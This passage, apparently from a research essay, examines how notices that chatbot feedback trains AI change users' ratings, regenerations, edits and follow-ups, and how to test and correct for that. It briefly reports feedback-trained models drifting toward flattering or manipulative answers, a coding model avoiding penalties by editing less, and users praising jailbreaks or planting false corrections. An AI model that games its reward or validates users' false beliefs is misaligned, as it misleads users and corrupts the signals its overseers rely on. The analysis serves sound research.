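A second prediction is that people will rate responses less often in conversations about health, money or relationships, especially if they know that pressing thumbs up or down can send the whole conversation to the company. The remaining ratings on these subjects would come from people who are less worried about privacy or who did not read the notice.

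Protest is probably rare, but most users rate so few answers that a few protesters can shift the totals. Suppose all users receive the same number of answers and rate 0.6% of them, the rate for the software developers' assistant described earlier, and 70% of ratings are positive. If one user in 1,000 then learns about the training and gives every answer a thumbs-down, these protesters would supply about 14% of all ratings, and the positive share would fall to 60%. Other objectors may protest by never rating, which would barely change the totals.

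### Regenerations

People ask for another answer when the first is wrong, but also when it is good. A user may want more names for a cat, be curious how much the answers vary, or want a story to go differently. Others regenerate after a technical failure, or hoping the chatbot will agree to something it just refused.

Cooper and Zafiroglu found that 62.9% of their respondents had at some point given feedback after regenerating an answer. At the time, ChatGPT showed users a prompt to rate the new answer as better, worse or the same. This rating is more informative than the regeneration itself, since "the same" or "worse" suggests that the first answer wasn't the problem. The survey did not include a question about why people had regenerated answers.

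Repeated prompts are similarly ambiguous. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorts WildChat users' later messages into four types, one of which is the same prompt repeated with nothing added. Such a repeat doesn't show what was missing from the earlier response, as a follow-up like "shorter, please" would.

An ordinary notice will probably have little effect on regenerations. People regenerate because they want another answer now, whether or not the request trains a model. They also have little privacy reason to stop, since the company already has the prompt and regenerating reveals almost nothing new about them.

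A notice that mentioned regenerations could have more effect. Users who learned that the company counts each regeneration as a vote against the first answer might stop regenerating answers they liked just to see a different one, because they would think the vote unfair. Suppose users regenerate 20 of every 100 answers, 15 because the answer was bad and five for variety. If the notice cuts the five to two, the rate falls from 20% to 17%. An analyst could conclude that the chatbot had improved, although it gives as many bad answers as before. The remaining regenerations would be a better sign of a bad answer, because 88% of them would follow one, compared with 75% before the notice.

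Some users might regenerate good answers to teach the chatbot their preferred style. This seems more likely with a personal assistant, and on apps such as Chai, where people already regenerate many replies until the story goes the way they want. When ChatGPT asks whether the new answer was better, the user's reply is a rating, so disclosure should affect it much as it affects thumbs up or down.

### Edits

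A user who rewrites part of an answer shows what she wanted instead, which a thumbs-down doesn't. But an edit may also be a sign that the answer was useful, because people seldom bother to correct a useless one. A programmer may change working code to match her team's style, or because her manager has changed the requirements. If she leaves the AI's code alone, it may be good, or she may not have checked it.

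In Jackson and colleagues' test on real users, the retrained coding model's edits stayed in the program 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. But because the model received no penalty for code it did not write, it also began to avoid bad scores by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky changes. The developers noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

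Knowing that their choices train a model will probably have little effect on whether people keep useful edits. A programmer who deletes good code to influence a model has to write it again, and few people would do that for a model they share with strangers. A writer can more easily reject a good sentence to teach a personal assistant her style, so people are more likely to use prose edits to steer such an assistant.

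More likely, experts will make their most valuable corrections outside the chatbot. A lawyer who fears being replaced, like the workers in Cullen and colleagues' experiment, might accept a chatbot's draft, copy it into another program and fix it there. The log would then show that she accepted the draft unchanged, though she found it inadequate.

### Follow-up messages

A follow-up can correct the chatbot, add a forgotten detail, praise the answer or start on something new. Peng and colleagues sampled 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat and found that 17% expressed dissatisfaction, 1% were positive and 82% were neutral. Of the neutral messages they checked by hand, about 86% were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

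In longer conversations, by contrast, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* classified 83.15% of messages after the fifth turn as new attempts at the same request that included some kind of feedback. This category includes messages from people who were only adding detail, so 83% is not the share of users who were unhappy. Still, the figure means that people who persist with a difficult task supply much of the feedback.

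Even praise can be misleading. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. In records from a website where people compare chatbots, many of the people giving praise were trying to get the chatbot to break its rules and encouraging it to continue. They wanted to influence that conversation, so they did not need to know anything about training.

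Disclosure will probably change what people write more than how often they write, because they still have to send another message to get what they need. Some may explain their corrections more fully. Others may leave out their employer's name or their medication, get a less suitable answer, and complain. The complaint would seem to show a fault in the chatbot, although the user had withheld information needed for a better answer.

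An attempt to teach the model is easier to recognise in a message than in a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because users may say what they are doing. A user who writes "for future reference, this drug has a new name" is clearly trying to teach it. Malicious attempts can be less obvious. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model by using the user's next message as evidence of how the model should have answered. The paper warns that this method cannot by itself distinguish well-meant messages from attempts to corrupt the model. If more people learn that their corrections train a chatbot, more of them may deliberately submit false ones.

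### Disclosure beside larger problems

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) gives three reasons why user feedback can encourage harmful answers. People like to hear that they are right, they rate an answer before they see its consequences, and a few deliberately reward bad behaviour. Only the third depends on people thinking about what their feedback will do, so hiding every notice that feedback trains AI would leave the first two in place.

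Users' ratings of Claude show a taste for validation. *Who's in Charge?* classified more than 500,000 rated conversations by whether they risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways they seemed to regret, so people do give lower ratings when they recognise harm.

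Missing ratings can cause even larger errors. In the deployment that Morandi and Viswanathan cite, correcting for them moved the quality estimate by 49 points. By comparison, the earlier calculation for a notice that only 5% of users read gave a fall of less than one point. Classifying follow-up messages automatically also introduces errors. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, a language model sorting messages into positive, negative and no feedback agreed with human annotators only 55.4% of the time.

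A notice on a consent screen is therefore probably a minor concern for an analyst who wants to know how satisfied users are overall. It matters more to a company looking for small improvements. Cursor's gains were 2% to 3%, and Han and colleagues' moderate version increased hearts by 9.7%. In Cen and colleagues' music player, a message saying that likes would count for more raised the number of ratings by about a third. If people reacted the same way to a similar message beside a chatbot's heart button, it could increase hearts as much as the most aggressive training did.

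The effect of disclosure is also hard to separate from other changes over time. In the Claude ratings, the share of conversations with a risk of distortion rose sharply around June 2025. *Who's in Charge?* suggests several possible causes, including new models, users who had become more open about their problems, and a change in who gave ratings. Anthropic announced its new training terms on 28 August, too late to explain that rise. But conversations in which the harm seemed to have already happened became less common towards the end of 2025, after many users had seen the new notice. The new terms are one possible reason, although Claude's rating dialog had mentioned training before they were announced.

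## Measuring the effect in a live system

A company can measure how a disclosure changes feedback by showing randomly chosen groups of users different notices during the same weeks. New models and news stories then affect every group alike, whereas they affected Claude's ratings differently before and after the 2025 change of terms.

### What to randomise

The company can't leave a control group uninformed, because every user is entitled to a true account of how it uses their data, but it can vary what it does beyond the legal minimum. Every user would get the same full notice at sign-up, default setting and way to opt out. A random half would also see a more prominent notice, such as a line of text beside the thumbs buttons. Other tests could vary the timing (at sign-up or just before the first rating) or the wording ("we train on your chats" or "we train on your chats and ratings").

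Each wording shown to users has to be true. Cen and colleagues told some of their six groups that likes or listening time would count for more, although their player picked songs at random. A company can say this only if it really gives likes or listening time more weight.

Spotify's *Encouragement Designs and Instrumental Variables for A/B Testing* describes the same approach for features the company can't withhold from anyone. In an encouragement design, everyone gets the feature, and a random group also sees a banner encouraging them to use it. In a disclosure test, the prominent notice is the encouragement, and taking in the information corresponds to using the feature.

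The company should assign accounts rather than visits to groups, and keep each account in the same group on every device. Someone who sees the prominent notice on her phone and the plain one on her laptop belongs to neither group.

### What to count

The easiest outcome to count is the amount of feedback, per user and per answer shown. The second is the content of the feedback, such as the share of positive ratings for each subject. The third is how well the feedback agrees with an independent measure of what the user wants.

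A change in the amount of feedback doesn't show that the feedback has become less accurate. The invented figures below compare the result of a plain notice with three possible results of a prominent one. Users judge each answer again some days after rating it, and the company counts how many original ratings match the later judgements.

| Result | Ratings per 1,000 users | Ratings that match | Agreement |
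|---|---|---|---|
| Plain notice | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Prominent notice: more people teach carefully | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| Prominent notice: more people steer | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| Prominent notice: careless raters stop | 60 | 54 | 90% |

The second and third rows have the same number of ratings, but those in the third are close to useless, since guessing between like and dislike would match about half the time. In the last row, the company loses 40% of its ratings, and the rest are more accurate. The number of ratings could also stay at 100 while some users stop rating and others start.

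The right independent measure depends on what the analyst wants to know. Analysts can use a later rating to learn what people endorse on reflection, or a paid choice to learn what people value enough to give something up for. For instance, the company could offer a sample of users either another month with their current assistant or a small sum of money.

The notice may also affect the independent measure. The company can test this by asking people from both groups to judge the same answers, after truthfully promising not to train on their judgements. If the groups judge the answers differently, the notice has affected the measure.

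### From seeing a notice to knowing

The difference between the groups is the effect of showing people the prominent notice. The analyst needs one more step to estimate the effect of knowing about the training.

Let *c* be the share of users who know about the training only if they get the prominent notice, and *τ* the average change in their behaviour. If the notice affects nobody else, the earlier formula for the effect of being told becomes

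group difference = *c* × *τ*

Users who know whichever notice they get are equally common in both groups, so *c* is the difference between the groups in the share informed. Dividing by it gives

*τ* = group difference ÷ difference in the share informed

Suppose users like 50% of answers if they don't know about the training and 48% if they do. If 30% of users know with the plain notice and 50% with the prominent one, the like rates are 49.4% and 49.0%, and the estimated effect of knowing is −0.4 ÷ 0.2 = −2 points.

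This figure describes only the 20% of users who learned from the prominent notice. As Spotify points out, who belongs to this group depends on the message, since someone who learns from one might ignore a slightly different one. The test can't show how the half who never noticed would react if they did.

The company also has to measure who is informed. It could ask a random sample from each group what happens when they press thumbs-up, but only after collecting their feedback, because the question may inform them. With 2,000 answers per group, the 20-point difference would have a margin of error of about 3 points. That uncertainty alone would let the estimated effect range from about −1.7 to −2.4 points.

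Wrong answers to this question cause a bias that a larger sample won't remove. If 30% of uninformed users guess correctly and 10% of informed users answer wrongly, the measured difference between groups in the share of informed users shrinks from 20 points to 12. The estimate then becomes −0.4 ÷ 0.12 = −3.3 points, which is two-thirds too large. *Bounding causal effects in survey experiments with noncompliance or inattention* describes inattentive people as especially prone to such errors and gives a method for calculating the range of effects consistent with a noisy measure.

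### When prominence does more than inform

The calculation depends above all on the assumption that prominence changes behaviour only by informing people. If a pop-up annoys users enough to lower everyone's like rate by 0.2 points, that accounts for half of the 0.4-point difference, and the effect of knowing is −1 point rather than −2. Because the calculation divides by a small share, it magnifies any such side effect, here fivefold.

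The assumption is especially doubtful for privacy notices. A prominent notice also reminds people who already know that their feedback trains AI, and the privacy experiments described earlier suggest that a reminder can change behaviour by itself. The estimated effect on newly informed people would then include some of the reaction of people who had known for months.

A company can reduce the first problem by showing the plain group an equally prominent message about something else, such as a keyboard shortcut, so that both groups have the same interruption. To check for the second, it can look at users who had opened the training setting before the test. Most of them presumably already knew that their feedback trains AI, so if the prominent notice changes their ratings, it has an effect beyond informing them.

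Spotify describes a tension between this assumption and the need for an effective encouragement. A discreet line of text may inform hardly anyone, which makes the estimate unstable, while a full-screen warning informs many people but is more likely to affect them in other ways. If the company suspects a side effect, it can repeat the calculation with several plausible effect sizes, as in the example of the annoying pop-up, and see whether the conclusion still holds.

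The estimate also assumes that the prominent notice makes no one less informed. A user who closes every pop-up unread but would have read the same words in a menu violates this assumption. Such users are probably rare, and a few would have little effect on the estimate unless the notice informed hardly anyone else.

### How many ratings the test needs

For two groups of equal size with like rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual formula for the number of ratings per group is

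*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, so the test would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. The formula assumes one rating per user. For a fall from 50% to 48%, it gives 7.84 × 0.4996 ÷ 0.0004, or about 9,800.

That number would be enough if the prominent notice informed everyone in its group and nobody already knew. In practice the notice informs only some people, which dilutes the measured effect, and the number needed grows with the square of that dilution. If the measured effect is halved, the number needed quadruples.

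| Extra users informed by the prominent notice | Difference between the groups | Ratings needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 points | 9,800 |
| 50% | 1 point | 39,000 |
| 20% | 0.4 points | 245,000 |
| 5% | 0.1 points | 3.9 million |

If only one user in 20 rates anything during the test, getting 245,000 raters per group requires 4.9 million users per group. Only the largest chatbots could run such a test. A smaller company would do better to put the message beside the rating buttons, where more people will take it in, than to wait for more data. Doubling the gap between the groups in the share of users who know their feedback trains AI cuts the number of users needed by three-quarters.

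Detecting a shift that depends on content takes even more data. To test whether the effect is 2 points larger for health questions than for others, the company has to compare two differences, each based on only part of the data. Even if half of all ratings concerned health, this would take four times as many ratings as detecting a 2-point difference overall. Health is a much smaller share of most chatbots' traffic, so the test would need more than that. The company should also choose the subjects that matter most before it starts, because if it checks many, it may find one that differs by chance.

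### Keeping the model the same

Random assignment doesn't help if the two groups use different models. An engineer might release an update to the group with the prominent notice a week early, and the update's effect would then look like an effect of the notice. The company can catch this by sending a fixed set of test prompts to both versions of the product every day and checking whether the answers differ systematically.

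When the model is retrained on feedback from the prominent group, the notice can change the answers that both groups get, because the plain group uses the same model. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of such leakage in a large recommender. Its developers promoted recent content in randomly chosen countries and left the algorithm unchanged in the rest. Among the unchanged countries, those whose viewing had overlapped more with the treated countries engaged more with the promoted content during the test.

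The simplest remedy is to stop retraining the model while the test runs. The difference between the groups then measures people's direct reaction to the notice. It doesn't include the effects of a new model learning from that reaction, which a company will also want to know when deciding whether to keep the notice.

To include that later effect, the company can train a separate model on each group's feedback. *BAFF* (2026), a paper on advertising auctions, calls shared logs "data-rich but biased" and separate logs "unbiased but data-starved". If a tenth of users get the prominent notice, their model learns from a ninth as much data as the other group's model and may be worse for that reason alone. Brennan and colleagues describe a fix in which two equally small groups each have a model trained on their own feedback, and everyone else is left out of the comparison.

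Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, proposes using all the data but weighting it. A model predicts the probability that each record came from the treatment group. If the groups are equal in size and 80% of records of some kind come from the prominent group, each of those records gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 when training the prominent group's model and 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 when training the other. Si's main setting relies on the exogeneity assumption, which a disclosure test is meant to check. The method can still work, but the predicted probability has to depend on the reaction as well as the item, since informed users may react differently to the same answer. Brennan and colleagues add that such probabilities may be hard to estimate in practice.

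Shared training can even reverse a test's result. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, analyse a recommender that always shows whatever has done best so far. On its own, it can get stuck on a poor choice. When it shares data in a test with a recommender that experiments, it learns from those experiments without trying uncertain options itself, and can look like the better of the two.

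Li and colleagues suggest a check that uses the gradual rollout most companies already do. If overall results get worse as more users receive the version that seems better, the comparison between versions may have the wrong sign. In a disclosure test, for example, users with the prominent notice might seem slightly happier than the others at every stage, while satisfaction in both groups falls as the company extends the notice from 10% of users to 50%. This would suggest that the altered feedback is making the shared model worse for everyone.

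### Missing raters and frequent raters

A prominent notice may cause some people to stop rating. The raters in the two groups would then no longer be comparable, even though the full groups of users still would be. In a hypothetical test with 100,000 users per group, 10,000 people who see the plain notice give one rating each, and 50% of these ratings are likes. Only 9,000 people who see the prominent notice give a rating, and 48% of them give likes. The prominent notice therefore appears to lower the share of likes by 2 percentage points.

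If the notice stops some people from rating but prompts no one to start, the analyst can calculate the limits of its effect on the like rate. If the 1,000 missing raters would all have given a like, the matching 9,000 in the plain group would have a like rate of 44.4%, so the notice would have raised the rate by 3.6 points. If they would all have given a dislike, the matching rate would be 55.6%, and the notice would have lowered it by 7.6 points. Losing a tenth of raters is therefore enough to make the direction of the effect uncertain.

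The warning sign is a difference between the groups in the number of raters, or in what the company knew about the raters before the test, such as their usual subjects. An analyst can avoid the problem by counting outcomes for every assigned user, including those who never rate. In the example, likes fall from 50 to 43 per 1,000 users and dislikes from 50 to 47. The notice caused both falls, but the analyst can't tell from them how many people changed their standards and how many just stopped rating.

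Frequent raters cause the opposite trouble, because they make a small sample look large. If someone dislikes a chatbot's tone, her ten thumbs-down are closer to one opinion than to ten. When each user gives *m* ratings and any two ratings by the same user have a correlation of *ρ*, the number of ratings needed grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With ten ratings per user and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the test for a 2-point difference needs about 36,000 ratings from 3,600 users. An analyst who treats the ratings as independent will underestimate the standard error by almost half. Even if the notice had no effect, about 31% of such tests would appear significant at the 5% level.

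This failure shows up in an A/A test, in which both groups get the same notice. If far more than one in 20 random splits gives a "significant" difference, the standard errors are too small. Calculating them by user instead of by rating fixes this. *Experimental Design with Host Networks* (2026), a paper from Airbnb, combines an encouragement design with standard errors calculated for whole clusters of connected users. A chatbot company might need to do the same for colleagues who discuss a notice at work.

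### Why switching the notice on and off fails

A company that can't show different notices to different people could show everyone the prominent notice in some weeks and the plain one in others. Li and colleagues warn that in such switchback experiments one period can affect the next. This would almost certainly happen with a disclosure, because the changed behaviour persisted in Treiman and colleagues' games.

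Suppose the like rate is 50% in a first week with the plain notice, drops to 48% when the prominent notice appears, and stays there while the two notices alternate for four more weeks. The three plain weeks average 48.7% and the three prominent weeks 48%, so the effect looks like −0.7 points when it is −2. A plot by week would reveal the mistake, since the rate drops once and never recovers. To find out how long the habit lasts, the company needs to compare users who no longer see the prominent notice with users who have never seen it.

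### Introducing a notice country by country

If a company can't randomise at all, perhaps because its lawyers want one notice per country, it can introduce the notice in different countries at different times. The analyst then compares how feedback changed in a country that has just received the notice with how it changed over the same months in countries that don't have it yet.

In a hypothetical rollout, Spain gets the notice in March and Italy in June. From February to April, Spain's like rate falls from 60% to 57% and Italy's from 55% to 54%. Subtracting Italy's change from Spain's gives an estimated effect of −3 − (−1) = −2 percentage points. This assumes that the two rates would have moved in parallel without the notice, which would be hard to defend if they had been diverging over the winter.

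Staggering the dates helps to separate the effect of the notice from the effect of new models. A model released everywhere in April should change every country's rate in April, whereas the notice should change the rate in Spain in March and in Italy in June. The design fails if the company also releases its models country by country on the same schedule as the notice. In that case, the answers to the fixed test prompts should change when the ratings do.

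The comparison can also mislead if it uses countries that already have the notice. If Spain's rate is still falling by a point every two months as more people take in the notice, comparing Italy with Spain in June could make an Italian fall of 2 points look like a fall of only 1. The analyst should compare only with countries that have not yet received the notice, which means withholding it from some countries until the end.

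People in waiting countries may also hear about the training from abroad. The company can check by asking a sample of users in every country what they think happens to their ratings. Peukert and colleagues used a similar before-and-after comparison for the Unsplash photographers but did not measure how many knew about the release, so the 38% fall in uploads they found is an effect of the release, not specifically of learning about it.

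A rollout in 20 countries provides weaker evidence than its millions of users suggest. Brennan and colleagues note that when a company assigns whole clusters of users, such as countries, the effective sample size falls from the number of users to the number of clusters. This overstates the problem for the rate of likes, because a country's average varies far less than one person's ratings do. To check a result, a company can calculate the notice's "effect" as if it had arrived on various earlier dates. If the rate often changes by 1.5 points around these dates, a fall of 2 points after the real notice is weak evidence.

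### Users who try to please

Experimenter demand can distort any part of the test in which people know they are being studied, including the later ratings and the questions about training. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately create it to measure how far it could distort a result. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, using 11 standard tasks such as dividing money or making a risky investment. Some participants read that the researchers expected people shown these instructions to do more than they normally would, and others read that the researchers expected less.

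Behaviour differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations between the two versions of these weak hints. With a stronger message, which told participants they would do the researchers "a favor" by doing more or less, the difference was about 0.6 standard deviations. If the message is stronger than any hint already present in the study, the behaviour people would have shown without trying to please the researchers lies between the results for its two versions.

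To bound the effect of a notice, the company would give both messages to random parts of both groups:

lowest effect = prominent group told "less" − plain group told "more"

highest effect = prominent group told "more" − plain group told "less"

Suppose users are asked to rate answers again, and the share of answers they like depends on which message they receive. With the plain notice they like 47% or 53%, and with the prominent notice they like 45% or 51%. The effect of the prominent notice then lies between −8 points (45 − 53) and +4 points (51 − 47), so the study can't rule out that it had no effect. If the messages moved each group by only 1 point, from 49.5% to 50.5% with the plain notice and from 47.5% to 48.5% with the prominent one, the range would be −3 to −1 points, and the study would still show that the prominent notice reduced likes.

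De Quidt and colleagues call their effect of 0.13 standard deviations modest, and it was small enough that they could still show that paying people increased their effort. The increase was between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations with the weak hints and between 0.23 and 1.21 with the strong ones. But for a rating that splits evenly between like and dislike, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so 0.13 is 6.5 points, more than three times the fall the company is trying to detect. Ratings may respond less than investments or gifts do, which is a reason to measure the response instead of assuming the same figure.

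The messages can be truthful. De Quidt and colleagues chose the phrase "participants who are shown these instructions" because the instructions include the hint, and the researchers expected the hint to work. The method assumes that few people do the opposite of what they are told. In a test that gave the same people a task before and after a strong message, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't change and 5% moved the other way. Paid participants have little reason to defy a researcher, so a company should expect more defiance from users who resent the training.

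Other evidence suggests that demand seldom overturns a large effect. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tried to spoil four well-known results with strong messages that pushed the two sides of each comparison in opposite directions. The messages did not eliminate or reverse any real difference, either among students or online. But in the larger online samples, they produced a false difference where there should have been none. A disclosure test with hundreds of thousands of raters is far larger, so even a slight wish to please could show up as a statistically significant effect.

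Whether the wish to please counts as an error depends on what is being estimated. De Quidt and colleagues note that workers may respond to incentives partly because they want to please an employer, and that a researcher interested in the total effect should include that part of the response. Likewise, if a notice reads "your ratings help us improve" and users press thumbs-up more often to be helpful, a company predicting next month's ratings should count the extra thumbs-up, but an analyst estimating how much people enjoyed the answers should not. If the change appears in the survey but not in the ordinary logs, the likely cause is a wish to please the researchers, which the notice won't produce in everyday use.

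## Correcting the estimates and deciding which feedback to use

If some people are missing from the feedback data, an analyst can give more weight to ratings from people who resemble them. Weighting can't correct the ratings of people who rate differently because they know their feedback trains AI. To correct those ratings, the analyst needs a model of how they changed or an independent measure to compare them with.

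### Weighting by the chance of consent

Suppose that half of a chatbot's users are heavy users, of whom 80% consent to training, and that heavy users like 60% of answers. The other half are light users, of whom 40% consent, and they like 40% of answers. If every user counts equally, the true like rate is 50%. But out of every 100 users, the log contains 40 heavy users and 20 light ones, so it shows

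(40 × 60% + 20 × 40%) ÷ 60 = 53.3%

To correct this, the analyst weights each person in the log by the inverse of their chance of consenting. A heavy user gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 and a light user gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5. The 40 heavy users then count as 50 people and the 20 light users also count as 50, which restores the true rate of 50%.

Researchers who study recommender systems call this inverse propensity scoring, and *PUID* (2026) describes its use for missing ratings. To account for both consent and rating, an analyst can multiply the chance that a user consents by the chance that a consenting user rates the answer, then weight each rating by 1 divided by that product. If 40% of light users consent and 2% of those rate a given answer, each of their ratings gets a weight of 1 ÷ (0.4 × 0.02) = 125.

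Weights that large make an estimate unstable. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) warns that the method adds a lot of variance and depends heavily on getting the chances right. Suppose that only 4% of light users consent, and that the company has 10,000 users, half of them light. If everyone who consents gives one rating, the log holds 4,000 ratings with a weight of 1.25 and 200 with a weight of 25. These are about as precise as the following number of equally weighted ratings:

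(sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights) = 10,000² ÷ 131,250 ≈ 760

The analyst has 4,200 ratings, but the weighted estimate is only as precise as one from 760 unweighted ratings. A common remedy is to cap the weights, which is called clipping. A cap of 10 raises the precision to that of about 1,870 ratings, but it brings back some of the bias, moving the estimate from 50% to 54.3%. Weighting can't correct for a group in which nobody consents.

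To estimate the chance of consent, the analyst has to know how refusers differ from other users, which is difficult because refusers have not agreed to share their data. A company usually knows how active each account is. For more detailed information, *DiPPS* (2022) proposes sending a statistical model to people who declined to share their usage data and collecting its results under local differential privacy. Each device adds random noise to its reply, so one reply reveals little about the person, but thousands of replies still give a usable average. People who declined may object even to this, so a company that uses the method should tell them.

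### When privacy concern affects both consent and ratings

Weighting by usage works only if, at each level of usage, users who consent and users who refuse like the same share of answers. Privacy concerns can make this untrue. Both invented cases below produce the log described above, in which consenting heavy users like 60% of answers and consenting light users like 40%.

| Quarter of users | Consent rate | Like rate in case 1 | Like rate in case 2 |
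|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, relaxed about privacy | 100% | 66% | 54% |
| Heavy, worried | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Light, relaxed about privacy | 60% | 44% | 36% |
| Light, worried | 20% | 28% | 52% |
| All users | 60% | 47% | 53% |

In case 1, worried users like fewer answers, perhaps because they leave out details and get worse advice. The true rate is 47%, so weighting by usage, which gives 50%, is still 3 points too high but better than the raw 53.3%. In case 2, worried users like more answers, perhaps because they ask only easy, harmless questions. The true rate is then 53%, so the raw figure is nearly correct and the weighted one is 3 points too low. An analyst can't tell from the log which case applies.

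This correction is often easier for recommender systems. According to *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025), all the information behind a recommender's past recommendations is available to it, so an analyst can in principle adjust for it. A company has no such record of how worried a user is, but it may have indirect signs, such as visits to the privacy settings. Weighting by those signs as well as by usage would remove part of the error.

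*Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes two remedies for the bias that remains after weighting. One is to calculate the largest error an unmeasured factor could cause. In the example, 40% of users refuse consent. If their like rate differs from that of consenting users with similar usage by at most 10 points, the weighted estimate of 50% is off by at most 0.4 × 10 = 4 points, so the true rate lies between 46% and 54%. The analyst has to justify the 10-point limit, but a reader who thinks it is too low can easily redo the calculation with another.

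The other remedy is to calibrate the estimate with data from a randomised experiment. For consent, a company could randomise the consent screen itself. Suppose that 60% of users consent on one screen and like 53.3% of answers, while 75% consent on a clearer screen and like 52%. If everyone who would accept the first screen would also accept the second, and neither screen affects ratings, the extra 15% of users like

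(75 × 52% − 60 × 53.3%) ÷ 15 ≈ 47%

of answers. These reluctant consenters are probably a better guide to the remaining refusers than the people who consented readily.

### Choosing a consent screen for the data it produces

The wording and default of a consent request can change who agrees as well as how many agree. In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023) asked 5,028 Facebook users how much money they would want for sharing their posts, likes and other data. The researchers randomly varied the default and the range of prices shown. An opt-out default lowered asking prices by 14% to 22% compared with an opt-in default. Showing prices of $0 to $50 instead of $50 to $100 lowered asking prices by 37% to 53%.

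People who asked for less money were on average younger, poorer and less educated, and clicked on more ads. The default and the price range also affected them more. A company that picks the screen that gets the most people to consent can therefore end up with even more data from groups that were already overrepresented. In Lin and Strulov-Shlain's calculations based on the experiment, switching from the request that collected the most data to the one that collected the most representative data cut bias by an average of 46.5% and the amount of data by only 7.7%.

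That is a good trade-off for an analyst who would otherwise need large weights. But these figures measure bias in characteristics such as age and income. A sample can match the population on those and still differ from it in privacy concern or opinions of answers.

The experiment also gives a reason to doubt the calculation about reluctant consenters. The low price range reduced most people's asking prices, but the share who asked for extremely high prices or refused to sell at any price rose from 15.5% to 21.2%. If a consent screen persuades some people and puts off others, the resulting group of consenters is not simply the first group plus some extra people.

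### Separating disclosure periods and groups of users

Weighting leaves the awareness effect in place, because it only changes how much each altered rating counts. To compare two models, an analyst should calculate the difference between them within each disclosure period and then average those differences. Pooling the ratings first can reverse the result, as in this invented example:

| | Model A | Model B |
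|---|---|---|
| Before the notice | 60% of 9,000 ratings | 62% of 1,000 ratings |
| After the notice | 50% of 1,000 ratings | 52% of 9,000 ratings |
| Both periods pooled | 59% | 53% |

B is 2 points better in both periods but looks 6 points worse overall, because most of its ratings came after the notice had lowered the like rate.

To estimate the like rate itself, the analyst needs to model informed and uninformed users separately. The randomised test of two notices described earlier makes this possible even if the company doesn't know which individuals are informed. Suppose a plain notice leaves 30% of users informed and a prominent one 50%. Suppose also that medical answers get a like rate of 54% with the plain notice and 50% with the prominent one. Informing another 20% of users lowers the like rate by 4 points, so extending that trend in a straight line gives 60% if nobody is informed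 and 40% if everybody is. If recipes get 54% with both notices, the analyst would correct the medical ratings and leave the recipe ratings alone.

Extending the line assumes that people who already knew about the training reacted as strongly as those who learned from the prominent notice. It also magnifies random error. If the 54% and 50% figures each have a standard error of 1 point, the 60% estimate has a standard error of about 2.9 points.

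### Anchoring the record to independent judgements

A company can avoid modelling users' reactions if it measures some preferences directly. It could take a random sample of rated answers and ask the same users to judge them again, after a truthful promise not to train on the new judgements. The analyst then corrects the log by the average difference:

corrected rate = logged rate + average of (independent judgement − logged rating) in the sample

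Suppose 57% of the ratings in a huge log are likes. When users re-rate a sample of 1,000, they change 10% of the sampled ratings from like to dislike and 5% from dislike to like. The corrected like rate is therefore 5 points lower, at 52%. Its standard error is about 1.2 points, compared with 1.6 points for an estimate from the 1,000 new ratings alone. The log adds precision because most old and new ratings agree. If half of them disagreed, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one from the new ratings alone.

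*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) uses a related idea to separate what users value from how they engage. It relies on an anchor variable, which links unobservable value to logged behaviour. A signal makes a poor anchor if users change how they give it when they learn about training. For example, thumbs-up ratings can't be used to correct viewing time if the notice has altered both.

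The correction applies only to the kinds of users and answers in the sample. A sample drawn from the log leaves out refusers, so the company should invite them too and weight the results to account for those who decline. If it has enough judgements, it should also calculate separate corrections for sensitive subjects, because an average correction of −5 points could be the result of −15 for health and almost no correction for recipes. The company will need a new sample if it changes the notice or makes it more prominent.

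### Models that allow for manipulation

If people will alter a signal once they know how a system uses it, a developer can allow for that when choosing how much weight to give the signal. The best field evidence comes from *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), which tested this approach on 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. The researchers built an app that imitated digital lenders, which decide on loans partly from how applicants use their phones. The app recorded features such as the number of calls and texts, but not their content.

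The model assumes that each person has a natural level of every behaviour and that moving away from it gets steadily harder. In its simplest form,

observed behaviour = natural behaviour + reward per action ÷ cost of changing it

The researchers measured natural behaviour in weeks without incentives. In other weeks they paid people for a single behaviour, such as receiving calls, and estimated the cost of changing that behaviour from how much it changed. The cost was 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls, so a reward of half a US cent per action would add about 14 texts a week but only one call. The robust model uses the weights that will fit best after people have responded to them, whereas a standard model uses the weights that best fit natural behaviour.

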